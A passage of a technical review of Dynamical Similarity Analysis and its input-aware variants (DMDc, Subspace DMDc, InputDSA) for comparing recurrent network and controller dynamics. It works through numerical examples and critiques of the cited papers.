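A and B both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so the eigenvalue form of the distance is 0. For the orthogonal form, the best alignment rotates B by about 34 degrees, which gives a matrix with rows (1.239, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.161). Subtracting A leaves rows (0.339, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.339), so the distance is 0.854. Without any rotation it would be 1.

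Starting from (0, 1), system A halves the state at each step. System B moves it to (1, 0.5), then (1.4, 0.25), then (1.51, 0.125), so the state grows to about 1.5 times its initial length before it starts to decay. States can grow temporarily when eigenvectors nearly line up, and those of B are only 22 degrees apart, while those of A are at right angles. It is defensible to treat the two systems as the same, because a skewed set of axes turns B into A, which makes them linearly conjugate. It is also defensible to treat them as different, since anyone who cares how strongly a network amplifies a disturbance would want to tell them apart.

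The eigenvalue form thus ignores the angles between eigenvectors. *Koopman Learning with Episodic Memory* (2023) compares both the eigenvalues and their Koopman modes, the associated patterns of activity, because it aims to find past periods that predict similar future behaviour. The orthogonal form accounts for the angles but ignores which rotation or reflection produced the match. It would not penalize an alignment that pairs a pattern spread over 75 time steps in one network with a brief pattern in the other.

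Huang and colleagues call the eigenvalue form a special case of the orthogonal one because it applies the same formula to diagonal matrices of eigenvalues and allows C only to reorder them. The eigenvalue distance can still be larger than the orthogonal distance. Suppose one system sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 0) and another sends it to (x₂, 0.01x₁). The matrices differ by 0.01 in one entry, so the orthogonal distance is at most 0.01. But the eigenvalues are both 0 for the first system and ±0.1 for the second, so the eigenvalue distance is 0.141. A small fitting error can therefore produce a large difference in eigenvalues.

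### Distance scales

The table compares four pairs of 2 × 2 matrices on different scales. The third column of numbers is the Frobenius distance divided by the sum of the two matrices' norms, so it lies between 0 and 1.

| Pair | Frobenius | Angular (radians) | Frobenius ÷ sum of norms | Eigenvalues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations by 30° and 60°, both shrinking to 0.9 | 0.659 | 0.524 | 0.259 | 0.659 |
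| Same eigenvalues, different eigenvectors | 0.854 | 0.628 | 0.346 | 0 |
| Rotations by 30°, shrinking to 0.9 and to 0.45 | 0.636 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.636 |
| I and −I | 2.828 | 3.142 | 1 | 2.828 |

The choice of scale can change which networks look most alike. The third pair is slightly closer than the first in Frobenius distance but further apart after division by the norms. Its angular distance is zero, because the angle doesn't depend on the overall size of a matrix. Yet one system in the third pair loses 10% of its activity per step and the other loses 55%, so one controller could retain an observation that the other would lose.

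Ostrow and colleagues give the range of the angular distance as 0 to π. The identity matrix I and its negative are π apart because C(−I)C⁻¹ = −I for every C, so no alignment can reduce the angle. For many fitted operators, however, the distance cannot exceed π/2. The average of C B C⁻¹ over all orthogonal C is (tr B / r) I, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The best alignment gives an inner product with A at least as large as the average, which is tr A × tr B / r. If both traces are positive, the angle is therefore less than π/2. Operators fitted to short time steps usually have positive traces because most of their eigenvalues are close to 1.

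Time step and rank also vary between papers, and both change the distance even on the same scale. If we sampled the two damped rotations ten times as often, they would advance 3 and 6 degrees per step. Their angular distance would fall from 30 degrees to 3 and their Frobenius distance from 0.659 to 0.073, although the systems would be unchanged. If we instead raised the rank by arranging fifty copies of each rotation in a 100 × 100 matrix, the angular distance would still be 30 degrees, but the Frobenius distance would rise from 0.659 to 4.66. A Wasserstein distance usually averages over eigenvalues, whereas the formula above sums over them. The score that Godara and colleagues propose divides by the norm of the alignment matrix.

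### Searching for the best alignment

Ordinary Procrustes analysis has an exact solution that takes a single singular value decomposition. No such formula is available when C appears on both sides, so Ostrow and colleagues use gradient descent. They write

C = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹,

where S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. This formula, the Cayley transform, always gives an orthogonal C, so the search can change the entries of S freely. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01, and the distance levelled off in fewer than 200 steps.

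The Cayley transform gives only rotations, not reflections. This does not affect the distance if the rank is odd, because C and −C produce the same C B C⁻¹ and one of the two is a rotation. If the rank is even, the computed distance can be too large. For example, two damped rotations of 30 degrees per step in opposite directions are identical after a reflection, but their distance is 1.27 if C can only rotate. A complete search therefore also has to start from a version of B with one axis flipped.

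The problem is also nonconvex, so the search can stop at an alignment that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. Any alignment gives a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so a failed search can only overestimate how different two networks are. Researchers can reduce this risk by starting from several random alignments and keeping the smallest result. They can also test the search by comparing an operator with a randomly rotated copy of itself, which should give a distance of 0. The triangle inequality provides another check. If network 1 is 0.1 from network 2, and network 2 is 0.1 from network 3, then a computed distance of 0.5 between networks 1 and 3 must be too large.

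Computing time is the other difficulty. Each network needs only one fit, but each pair needs its own alignment. The 240 flip-flop networks form 28,680 pairs, which require 5.7 million steps at 200 steps per pair. Ostrow and colleagues say that computing time grows "at best" with r², the number of entries in the matrix, and standard matrix multiplication takes about r³ operations. Their experiments each took between an hour and a day on one graphics processor. The eigenvalue form is much faster, since it needs one set of eigenvalues per network and one matching problem per pair, which standard algorithms solve exactly. For networks with known inputs, Huang and colleagues use a different distance that ordinary Procrustes analysis can compute without iteration.

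### Fast DSA

Behrad and colleagues keep the orthogonal distance but change how they choose the rank and search for C. For each pair of recordings, the method works as follows:

1. Build the delay embedding of each recording and compute its singular values.
2. Multiply the median singular value by a constant that depends on the shape of the data matrix, about 2.86 for a square one. Count the singular values above this cutoff.
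3. Use the larger of the two counts as the rank for both recordings, and fit the operators.
4. Search for C without forcing it to be exactly orthogonal at every step.
5. Replace the final C with a nearby orthogonal matrix and compute the distance.

**Choosing the rank.** The cutoff comes from random matrix theory, which predicts how large the singular values of pure noise can be. If most of the singular values come from noise, their median indicates the noise level. On the projected Lorenz data, where AIC kept falling beyond the correct rank, the cutoff gave the correct rank of 3, even with moderate noise. A test on noisy Lorenz data supports using the larger of the two ranks, because the error on held-out data rose quickly when the rank was too low but only a little when it was slightly too high.

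The cutoff fails when there is almost no noise, because the median then reflects the signal and the rank comes out too high. The rank also depends on recording quality. In simulations of a network with a ring of stable states, the chosen rank was 156 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 855 and 29 at a ratio of 0.6. Since the method picks a rank for each pair, distances in the same table can come from matrices of different sizes, which the proof of the triangle inequality does not cover. Using the largest rank across the networks for every pair would avoid this.

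**Searching for C.** Behrad and colleagues offer three search methods. The first adds a penalty to the squared distance,

‖A − C B Cᵀ‖² + λ‖CᵀC − I‖²,

where λ sets how strongly to discourage a C that is not orthogonal. At the end it converts C to a rotation, which excludes reflections. The printed update rule uses a shortened gradient that, by the paper's own derivation, applies only to symmetric matrices. For general operators the gradient of the first term is −2(E C Bᵀ + Eᵀ C B), with E = A − C B Cᵀ.

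The second method, called Riemannian, moves C only in directions that keep it orthogonal to a first approximation, then corrects the small remaining error after every step. The third, called Landing, uses the same kind of direction but replaces the correction with a gentle pull towards orthogonality. With G as the gradient and η as the step size, its update is

C ← C − η[½(G Cᵀ − C Gᵀ)C + λ(C Cᵀ − I)C].

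The first term reduces the distance and the second reduces any departure from orthogonality. C can drift slightly from orthogonality during the search, but one correction at the end is enough.

To test the searches' accuracy, the team generated random matrices of sizes from 2 to 256 and paired each with a rotated copy, so the true distance was 0. They ran each method 10 times per size and counted any result below 0.001 as zero. The penalty and Riemannian methods found zero much less often once the matrices were larger than 2 × 2. Landing found zero more often than the original DSA search, and its error fell as the matrices grew. The team recommends landing as the default.

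All of these matrices were symmetric with positive eigenvalues, which makes the test easier than real use. Such matrices cannot produce oscillations, and the exact distance between two of them can be found by sorting their eigenvalues, without a search. Operators fitted to recurrent networks are rarely symmetric, so the test provides little evidence about local minima in practice.

The penalty method was slightly faster than Landing. The Riemannian method was faster than the original search on small matrices but slower on large ones. The paper's speed-up figures for full comparisons of ring networks are inconsistent. For tests that bend the ring into other shapes, the results section reports a speed-up of about 15 times, but the discussion reports at least 150 times. For tests that cut the ring into a line, the paper reports about 15 times overall and about 100 times in a separate comparison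 of the optimisation.

The new searches generally needed more steps than the original (117 versus 84 in one test), so the speedup comes from faster steps. A smaller rank may explain part of the speedup, since halving the rank reduces the computation needed to multiply two matrices by a factor of about eight.

**Comparison with eigenvalues.** Behrad and colleagues also compared Fast DSA with a quick method that uses only eigenvalues. They built two nonlinear systems whose linear parts had the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. Fast DSA separated the systems, while the eigenvalue method did so poorly, which they attribute to the eigenvectors. However, both linear parts are symmetric, so each has orthogonal eigenvectors, and a 45-degree rotation turns one part into the other. The orthogonal distance between them is therefore 0, and the separation must have come from the systems' different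 nonlinear terms or from the fitting. The pair above with distance 0.854 would be a better test of sensitivity to eigenvectors.

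## Testing the distance on networks whose dynamics are known

A DSA distance of 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the rank, the time step and the length of the recordings. Before comparing networks with unknown dynamics, researchers can run the same analysis on cases where they know what the answer should be.

### Baselines

**Two recordings of one network.** The distance measured between two recordings of the same network is the floor. The true distance is 0, so the floor comes from limited data or the alignment search. If each of the 10,000 entries in a rank-100 operator has an independent error of about 0.001, two estimates of it differ by about √(2 × 10,000) × 0.001 = 0.14 in Frobenius distance, although alignment may remove a little of this.

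Regression errors shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Splitting one recording in half therefore gives a floor about 1.4 times too high for comparisons between full recordings, so recording the network twice is better. Errors also add in squares, so if the floor is 0.14 and two networks are 0.15 apart, the real difference is only about √(0.15² − 0.14²) = 0.05.

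Comparisons with untrained networks, whose weights are random, show how much of a similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs. If two trained networks are no closer to each other than to untrained ones, the distance doesn't show that training gave them anything in common. Untrained controllers soon fail and end the episode, but replaying a trained controller's observations to them gives recordings of equal length.

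Researchers also need to test the distance on pairs of systems whose dynamics differ in a known way, because a method that rates everything as similar would do well on repeat recordings, and even a crude method may tell trained networks from untrained ones. Ideally the known differences vary in size, to show how small a change the distance can detect.

Suppose the floor is 0.05, networks that differ only in seed are 0.12 apart on average, and trained networks are 0.60 from untrained ones. A distance of 0.13 between a GRU and an LSTM would then be about what a change of seed produces.

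### Different shapes, same dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues compared their 240 flip-flop networks using DSA and Procrustes analysis of the averaged hidden states. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function under Procrustes, but they intermingled under DSA, with distances between pairs close to zero. They then trained a linear support vector machine to classify each network's architecture or activation function from the distances. It was highly accurate with the Procrustes distances but close to chance with the DSA distances.

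The team considers this the correct answer because it agrees with the fixed points found in the 2019 experiment. That experiment excluded networks with a different number of fixed points, but the only filter reported here is task error, so a few of the 240 networks may have had different dynamics.

The distances may also be small because much of the activity simply follows the three output bits. Every network received the same 64 input sequences and had to produce the same three outputs, and three principal components captured 95.9% of the variance in activity on average. If the activity mostly follows the outputs, any network that outputs the bits correctly could have a similar fitted operator, however it stores them. Fitting an operator to the target outputs alone would show how much of the similarity this explains.

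### Same averages, different dynamics

For the opposite test, Ostrow and colleagues used three simple models of how an animal accumulates noisy evidence before making a choice, which they took from Aniruddh Galgali and colleagues. In the bistable model, a small lead for one option grows until the state settles at one of two stable fixed points. The line attractor keeps a running total of the evidence. The model with a single fixed point gradually loses the evidence it has gathered.

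The first variable of the bistable model follows

dx₁/dt = ax₁³ + bx₁ + u + noise,

where u is a weak constant input of 0.1 or −0.1. The team drew a at random from −5 to −3 and b from 4 to 7. With a = −4 and b = 5.5, and leaving out u, small deviations from 0 grow at a rate of 5.5. The stable fixed points are at ±√(5.5/4) = ±1.17, where deviations shrink at a rate of 11. In the other two models the rates are the same everywhere.

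The team simulated 100 networks of each type, with 200 noisy runs per network. They chose inputs that made the average trajectories of all three types match. Only DSA clearly separated the types.

This test was easier than it looks for two reasons. Procrustes analysis compared only the matched averages, so it could not have succeeded. And in the published equations, only the bistable model has random coefficients. The other two models use fixed matrices, so the networks within each of those groups are nearly identical.

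Like DSA, stochastic shape metrics can use the noise. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* presents two examples of using them to compare noisy dynamics. These metrics compare the average trajectories and the spread of single runs around them, without explicitly modeling time.

The spread across runs is informative because it depends on the dynamics. Suppose noise adds a variance of s² at each step. If deviations persist, as they do along a line attractor, the variance after 500 steps is 500s². If they shrink by 0.5% per step, the variance levels off at about 100s². The test with matched averages is therefore good evidence for using single runs, but weaker evidence that the comparison needs fitted operators.

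### Bending a ring and cutting it

A ring attractor is a closed loop of stable states, which the brain appears to use to track the direction of the head. In the model that Ostrow and colleagues used, the position of a bump of activity on a ring of neurons stores the direction. A constant input moved the bump around the ring at a steady speed.

After each simulation, they transformed every neuron's activity s into

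r = 1/(1 + e^(−βs)),

with β between 0.1 and 4. This function is reversible, so the dynamics at every β are conjugate and the correct distance is known. The geometry changes a lot, however. At small β the ring is nearly flat, and two principal components explain 99% of the variance. At large β the ring bends in many directions, and they explain only 30%.

The team measured the distance from each version to the one with the smallest β. The DSA distance was stable, with a standard deviation of 0.0175 across all trials and values of β, compared with 0.13 for Procrustes across trials at a single value of β. Pooling over β would normally increase the spread, so this comparison if anything understates the advantage of DSA. The DSA distance was not exactly zero, which the team attributes to approximation or numerical error.

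They report the same invariance for a line attractor that follows dx/dt = A tanh(βx) + u + noise. This result is harder to interpret because β is now part of the rule. Close to the line, tanh(βx) is approximately βx, so the state returns to the line at a rate proportional to β. Changing this rate preserves topological conjugacy but should change the eigenvalues of the fitted operator, so a distance that stays flat as β varies may be missing a real difference.

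To change the topology, the team removed c neurons from one end of the ring. If each neuron connects to others up to l places away, the setting is

α = 1 − c/l.

The ring is intact at α = 1, and the team counts the network as a line at every lower value. They compared each network with one at α = 0, where no connections span the cut. The DSA distance stayed close to 0 until α reached about 0.9, then jumped to almost π/2.

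The team had expected the jump to come slightly before α = 1 because both the method and the data are partly random. The remaining connections may also explain why it comes early. If l is 50, α = 0.9 means only 5 neurons are missing, and many connections still cross the gap. The bump may be able to cross it too, in which case the network still behaves like a ring.

The size of the jump is more puzzling, because slow movement along a ring or a line should give many eigenvalues close to 1, which would keep the angle well below π/2. Part of the jump may therefore come from the fits. Testing how well they predict held-out runs could check this.

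The bending and cutting tests used different ranks, so their results can't be compared directly. The team says that the cutting result also held for much larger fitted models. The two tests show that DSA can be insensitive to a large change of shape and still detect a cut, but they don't establish a threshold for separating "same topology" from "different topology" in other networks.

### Learning rules

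DSA can also compare how networks change during training. Each time step is then an epoch, so the delays cover earlier epochs and the fitted operator describes the course of learning rather than how a trained controller's hidden state evolves while it acts.

Ostrow and colleagues tested this on two datasets, each with four learning rules. The first contains summary statistics of the weights and activity in image-recognition networks that span 10 architectures and 12 hyperparameter settings. The rules were Adam, gradient descent with momentum, and two alternatives to standard backpropagation called feedback alignment and information alignment. For each rule, they fitted 50 operators, each to a random selection of training histories. A linear classifier identified the rule with 88.5% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the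 rest.

They compare this with about 55% for a linear classifier in the study that supplied the data. The two figures are not directly comparable because each of their operators pools several histories. Cross-validation may also inflate the score if the random selections overlap, since the same network can then contribute to both the training and test sets.

The second dataset contains small three-layer linear networks, each trained for 1,000 epochs from a different random seed. The classifier reached 89% accuracy after the team merged two versions of feedback alignment into one class. With 50 networks per rule, always guessing the merged class would score 50%. The improvement over chance is therefore smaller than in the first dataset, where guessing would score 25%.

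### Reading a distance matrix

A comparison of n networks produces an n × n table of distances. Multidimensional scaling places the networks as points on a flat map so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. Some distortion is usually unavoidable; for example, four points on a flat map can't all be equally far apart. Plotting software may also stretch differences that are no larger than the floor until they fill the page. Including repeat recordings and untrained networks in the map gives it a scale.

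**Silhouette scores.** These measure how well a set of groups fits the distances. For each network,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.40, s is 0.75. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a negative score means that the network is closer to another group. The score ignores scale, so distances of 0.01 and 0.04 also give 0.75, even if both are below the floor.

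A classifier tests whether the distances predict a label such as architecture. Each network's features should be its distances to the training networks only, so that the test networks stay out of the fit. Test sets are often small. If 48 of the 240 flip-flop networks were held out and four architectures were equally common, guessing would have an expected accuracy of 25% with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so a single score of 35% would be weak evidence that the distances predict architecture.

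Suppose the average distance between GRUs and LSTMs is larger than the average within each group. A permutation test checks whether this could be due to chance by shuffling the labels among the networks many times and recalculating the difference. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three networks per group, there are only 10 ways to divide them, so the p-value can't be below 0.1. With five per group, there are 126 ways, and the minimum is 0.008. If the groups also differ in activation function, the labels should be shuffled only among networks with the same activation function.

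The test shuffles networks, not individual distances, because pairs that share a network are not independent observations. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and one unusual network affects 9 of them. A simple model shows how much this matters:

d(i, j) = μ + uᵢ + uⱼ + e(i, j)

Here μ is the overall average, uᵢ measures how unusual network i is, and e is noise specific to the pair. If u and e both have a variance of 1, the average of the 45 distances has a standard error of √(4/10 + 1/45) = 0.65. Treating the distances as independent would give √(3/45) = 0.26, which is too small by a factor of 2.5. Resampling whole networks, along with all their distances, gives a better interval. Training more networks reduces the standard error much more than recording the same ones for longer.

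### The Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit

Neuroscientists who fit models to brain recordings can't check the result against the circuit's true rule. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) address this in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* with simulated recordings for which the rule is known. They train a network on a task, convert its hidden activity into simulated nerve impulses, and train a second model to reproduce those impulses. They can then compare the second model's hidden activity with the first network's.

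The toolkit uses DSA to test whether features such as fixed points correspond one to one between the original network and a second model. The distance should increase if the model lacks a feature of the original or has one that the original lacks. A single distance doesn't show which error occurred, so the toolkit includes other scores that separate them. One measures how well the model recovers the neurons' true firing rates. Another measures how much of the model's hidden activity can be predicted linearly from the original's activity.

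The difference between these scores was clear in 35 models of the flip-flop network, with 2 to 64 hidden dimensions. The smallest models reproduced the firing rates poorly. As the models grew, their hidden activity contained more features that the original lacked. On another task, which stores a memory in the timing of an oscillation, the firing-rate score rose from 0.68 to 0.77 with larger models, while the score for hidden activity fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Choosing models by how well they predict firing rates would therefore have favoured less faithful ones.

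Versteeg and colleagues use the angular DSA distance and give its range as 0 to π/2. They emphasise relative distances because real comparisons don't always use the full range. If two models have distances of 0.2 and 0.4 from the original under the same settings, the first is the closer match, but a distance of 0.2 alone doesn't establish that the match is good.

The team has also become more cautious about ignoring geometry. In their 2025 preprint, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, they said that DSA should be insensitive to nonlinear distortions of the activity, but left open whether these could safely be ignored. In the 2026 paper, they warn that ignoring them is not always safe, because differences in geometry can reflect different solutions to a task.

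A more serious problem arises when a model has to infer the inputs as well as the dynamics. The team fitted several versions of LFADS, which infers both, to the flip-flop recordings. Some versions reproduced the original network's hidden activity almost exactly, but they relied on spurious inputs and had none of the relevant fixed points. Basic DSA uses only the activity, so it would receive nearly the same data whether a version's dynamics were right or wrong.

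The network in the toolkit most like a controller moves a simulated arm with six muscles and receives feedback from it. Given the true inputs, even a linear model that had failed on the flip-flop task appeared to capture the main structure of this network's activity. The team cautions that much of this structure may come directly from the inputs, so the match is weak evidence that the model has the right dynamics.

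## Separating a controller's own dynamics from its inputs

Basic DSA fits one matrix to the hidden states, and this matrix absorbs everything that moves them, including the observations. In a closed loop, this can hide a large difference between two controllers. Suppose a one-unit controller follows

h(t+1) = a h(t) + b o(t),

and the environment returns the observation o(t) = −0.6 h(t). Substituting the observation into the controller's rule gives

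h(t+1) = (a − 0.6b) h(t).

A controller with a = 1.1 and b = 1 therefore follows h(t+1) = 0.5h(t), and so does a controller with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. Both have a fitted operator of 0.5, so the DSA distance between them is 0. But if the observations are set to zero, only the second controller is stable, because its state shrinks by 20% per step while the first's grows by 10%.

The same controller can also appear to have different dynamics in two environments, which is the opposite error. If another environment returns 0.2h(t) as input, the controller with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 follows h(t+1) = 0.9h(t). The DSA distance between its dynamics in this environment and in the first is then 0.4.

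Even without feedback, inputs can make a network's own dynamics hard to identify. Suppose that a network loses half its state at each step, so a = 0.5, and receives a signal that keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, plus some noise. With b = 1, predicting each hidden state from the previous one gives a best-fit coefficient of 0.97, which makes the network look as if it has a long memory. If we also use the state before that, the fit finds eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.9, but we can't tell from the hidden states alone which one belongs to the network. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a nonlinear method for modelling brain recordings, warns that ignoring inputs can make the inputs' dynamics look intrinsic.

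### Why the observation has to vary independently

Saving the observations is not enough to recover a and b, because when o(t) is exactly −0.6h(t), every pair with a − 0.6b = 0.5 fits the recording perfectly. A standard least-squares routine returns the pair with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.37 and b = −0.22. These values are wrong for both controllers.

Now suppose that something else also affects the observation, so that o(t) = −0.6h(t) + e(t), where e(t) is independent of the hidden state. At h = 0.5 and e = 1, the observation is 0.7. The first controller moves to 1.25 and the second to 0.75. For the first controller, an undisturbed step from h = 1 and this disturbed step give two equations:

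a − 0.6b = 0.5

0.5a + 0.7b = 1.25

The only solution is a = 1.1 and b = 1. Replacing 1.25 with 0.75 gives the second controller's values, 0.8 and 0.5.

If the hidden state is also noisy, the standard error of b is roughly the standard deviation of the state noise, divided by the standard deviation of e(t) and by the square root of the number of steps. With state noise of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, an e(t) of 0.01 gives a standard error of 0.32, too large to reliably tell b = 1 from b = 0.5. An e(t) of 0.1 reduces it to 0.03. Large observations don't reduce the standard error if the hidden state already predicts them, because e(t) is then still small.

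### Dynamic mode decomposition with control

The matrix version of this regression is dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc), which Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014) introduced in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*. For a state x and an input u, it finds the matrices A and B that minimise

Σ ‖x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t)‖².

A describes the intrinsic dynamics, and B describes how the input enters the state. Ordinary DMD omits the input, so given enough data it returns A + BP instead of A, where P is the matrix that best predicts the current input from the current state. In the example above, P is −0.6.

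Proctor and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system whose first variable would grow by 50% per step without input. Feedback subtracts the variable's current value at each step, so the recorded values are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and the variable appears stable. Subtracting the known effect of the input recovers the true factor of 1.5. This works only because they supply the input matrix B. If B also had to be estimated from the same data, the minimum-norm least-squares solution would give a factor of 0.25.

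InputDSA (Huang et al., ICLR 2026) builds on this regression and applies a delay embedding to both the states and the inputs. For the plain DMDc fit, it reduces the two sets separately, because a joint singular value decomposition could favour whichever set has more numbers or a larger scale.

### Unobserved units and the subspace fit

DMDc goes wrong when the recording omits part of the system. Suppose that we record unit x but not unit z, and both receive the input u:

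x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + z(t) + u(t)

z(t+1) = 0.8z(t) + u(t)

Each input reaches x directly and then again through z. Replacing z with the past inputs that produced it gives

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + u(t−1) + 0.8u(t−2) + 0.64u(t−3) + …

A fit with delays assigns all these coefficients to the input, although the factor of 0.8 comes from the memory of z. So two networks that receive input in the same way could have different fitted B matrices if their unrecorded units differ.

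Huang and colleagues correct this with a method they call Subspace DMDc. It uses N4SID, an established algorithm from control engineering that estimates the unrecorded state before fitting the dynamics:

1. Divide the recording at each time step into a stretch of past values and a stretch of future values, for both the inputs and the recorded activity.
2. Remove everything that the future inputs can explain linearly from the future activity and from the past data.
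3. Predict what remains of the future activity from what remains of the past. The predictable part reflects the state at the dividing point.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition and keep the r strongest patterns as the estimated state.
5. Regress the next estimated state on the present one and the present input to obtain A and B.

The third step also removes noise that cannot be predicted from the past. The team chooses the rank and the number of delays by comparing predictions on held-out data with a baseline that copies the current value.

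The scale of the estimated state depends on the recording. With the standard N4SID scaling, doubling the input strength or recording for four times as long would shrink the fitted B of a one-unit system by about 30%, even if the system stayed the same. Recordings should therefore match in length and input strength, or the researcher should correct for the difference.

Researchers who record a controller's full hidden state may not need the subspace method. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* reports that the method was numerically unstable on reinforcement-learning networks with fixed random recurrent weights, producing joint distances above 10⁶. The suspected cause was that the recurrent weights put these networks near the edge of chaos, which made some matrices in the calculation almost impossible to invert. Plain DMDc gave stable results. However,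 leaving out an LSTM's cell state or discarding principal components makes the recording partial, and the bias can return.

### Joint, state and input distances

The next task is to compare A₁ and B₁ from one network with A₂ and B₂ from another. Huang and colleagues first combine each pair in a controllability matrix:

K = [B, AB, A²B, …]

The first block is the change in the state one step after a brief unit input, the second is the change two steps after it, and so on. The entries are 1, 1.1 and 1.21 for the controller with a = 1.1 and b = 1, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32 for the one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The two controllers were indistinguishable in closed loop, but the first controller's response to a pulse grows while the second's fades.

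InputDSA finds the rotation or reflection C that best aligns the two controllability matrices, then uses the same C for all three distances:

| Distance | Formula | Value for the two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | ‖C K₁ − K₂‖² | 1.53 |
| State | ‖C A₁ Cᵀ − A₂‖² | 0.09 |
| Input | ‖C B₁ − B₂‖² | 0.25 |

The joint value uses the three entries listed above. It would keep growing with more entries because the first controller is unstable, so comparisons should use the same number of entries. These formulas give squared distances, which may violate the triangle inequality, so clustering methods that rely on it should use the square roots.

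Researchers can also compute the state and input distances with separate alignments. The state distance is then ordinary DSA applied to a better estimate of A. If researchers have only a transformed version of the true input, they can align the input channels with a second rotation. This isn't needed for controllers that receive the same observation channels.

C appears only once in the joint formula, so ordinary Procrustes analysis solves it exactly. Huang and colleagues report that this takes about a millisecond, compared with about a second for the original DSA search. The fit is now the slowest step and takes about a minute on a laptop for 50 dimensions and 10,000 time points. The alignment can favour directions that respond strongly to input, which noticeably biased the state distance at around 30 dimensions. Adding blocks built from the transpose of A kept the error small up to at least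 150 dimensions.

If inputs can reach every direction of the state, the joint distance is zero only when the two systems are the same up to a rotation or reflection. The paper states this result without that condition, and its proof assumes only that the input matrix B is not zero. Suppose that two systems each have two units, and the input reaches only the first unit in each. The first units are identical, but the second unit keeps 90% of its state per step in one system and 20% in the other. The controllability matrices are then equal, so the joint distance is 0. The state distance is 0.49, so it can measure a difference that does not affect the joint distance.

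### Large and small Gramian eigenvalues

Multiplying K by its transpose gives the controllability Gramian, W = KKᵀ, whose eigenvalues describe how easily inputs can move the state in different directions. Huang and colleagues write that directions with small eigenvalues are easier to control. The standard convention is the reverse. The smallest input energy (the sum of squared inputs) that moves the state from zero to x is

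xᵀ W⁻¹ x,

so a large eigenvalue marks a direction that is cheap to reach. For example, suppose that a system has no memory and two inputs. The first moves the state along one axis at full strength and the second moves it along the other at a tenth of full strength. The Gramian's eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. Moving the state by 1 takes an input of 1 along the first axis, at an energy of 1, and an input of 10 along the second, at an energy of 100.

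The distances don't depend on the remark, so the slip doesn't affect them. Elsewhere in the paper, the team follows the standard convention when analysing brain recordings from rats that listened to clicks and turned towards the side with more of them. The norm of the Gramian fell by a median of 48% after the rats committed to a choice, which the team interprets as the activity becoming less controllable. In a later summary, Huang and colleagues also describe this norm as a measure of how easily inputs can steer the system.

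The paper's related remark that smaller eigenvalues of A imply greater controllability is also backwards for a one-unit system with a fixed b. Its Gramian approaches b²/(1 − a²), which falls from 5.3b² at a = 0.9 to 1.3b² at a = 0.5. In the rats, the fitted B was larger before the choice, which could explain the larger Gramian.

### A test with known intrinsic and input-driven dynamics

To test whether InputDSA separates A from B, Huang and colleagues generated two random versions of each and combined them into four systems. They recorded only two of each system's 20 dimensions, with some measurement noise. They ran each system four times for 5,000 steps, with a different smoothed random input each time. A correct state distance should group the 16 recordings by A, and a correct input distance by B.

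For one example set of systems, the silhouette scores, where 1 is a perfect grouping, were as follows:

| Fit | State distance | Input distance |
|---|---|---|
| DMD, without inputs | 0.60 | not estimated |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The subspace fit also consistently gave the best separation across 100 random seeds. DMDc's state distance was only slightly better than ordinary DMD's, and its input distance was poor, as expected from the bias caused by unobserved units. The noise floor of the DMDc input distance, measured between two halves of one recording, was about as large as the distance between different systems.

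The team then varied the size of the systems from 2 to 1,000 dimensions while still recording only two. The state distances became gradually less accurate as the systems grew, but the subspace fit's input distances stayed accurate at every size. Adding noise to the hidden dynamics barely changed the state scores but steadily lowered the input scores.

This is good evidence that the subspace fit handles missing units. However, the inputs were external signals that the systems could not influence, so the test did not cover feedback. The systems were also fairly easy to tell apart. The largest eigenvalue was scaled to 0.92 in one version of A and 0.82 in the other, and the entries of one B came from a much wider distribution than those of the other.

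### Noisy and substitute inputs

Neuroscientists rarely know the exact input to a brain region, so Huang and colleagues tested how much an inaccurate input matters. They altered the inputs from the synthetic test in ten ways, including adding noise, smoothing and blanking out random parts of the recording. They measured the accuracy of the altered inputs as the variance of the true input divided by the variance of the error. Even as this ratio fell towards 1, the correlation between the new distances and the originals generally stayed above 0.75. When they distorted the inputs with random polynomials instead, the state distances were the most robust and the input distances the least.

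They also tried substitutes for the true input in networks trained to move a simulated point mass to random targets. Each network had 64 hidden units and controlled the four muscles attached to the point mass. At each step it received 12 numbers covering proprioception (feedback from the muscles), visual input and its own last action. The team saved 20 copies of each network during training and computed the distances between the copies, first with the true observations as input and then with substitutes such as the actions, the position of the point mass or its velocity. They repeated this for 10 training runs.

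The state distances correlated strongly with the originals for every substitute, even random numbers. How well the input distances matched the originals depended more on the substitute. Combining the network's actions with the position of the point mass worked well, and substitutes that correlated more closely with the observations tended to give more accurate distances.

The result with random numbers is less reassuring than it seems. Random numbers can't help predict the hidden state, so the regression gives them almost no weight and A becomes the ordinary fit without inputs. The paper's own formula for a one-unit system shows this. With x as the state, u as the true input and v as the variance of the noise added to it, the estimate of a is

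a + b cov(x,u) v / [var(x)(var(u) + v) − cov(x,u)²].

As v grows, this approaches a + b cov(x,u)/var(x), the ordinary DMD estimate. The test therefore shows that fits with and without the true input gave similar patterns of distances between the 20 copies, but not that either fit recovered the intrinsic dynamics. The networks changed a lot during training, so many measures would probably place early copies far from late ones. The networks also acted in closed loop, so even the distances based on the true observations may have mixed their dynamics with the environment's.

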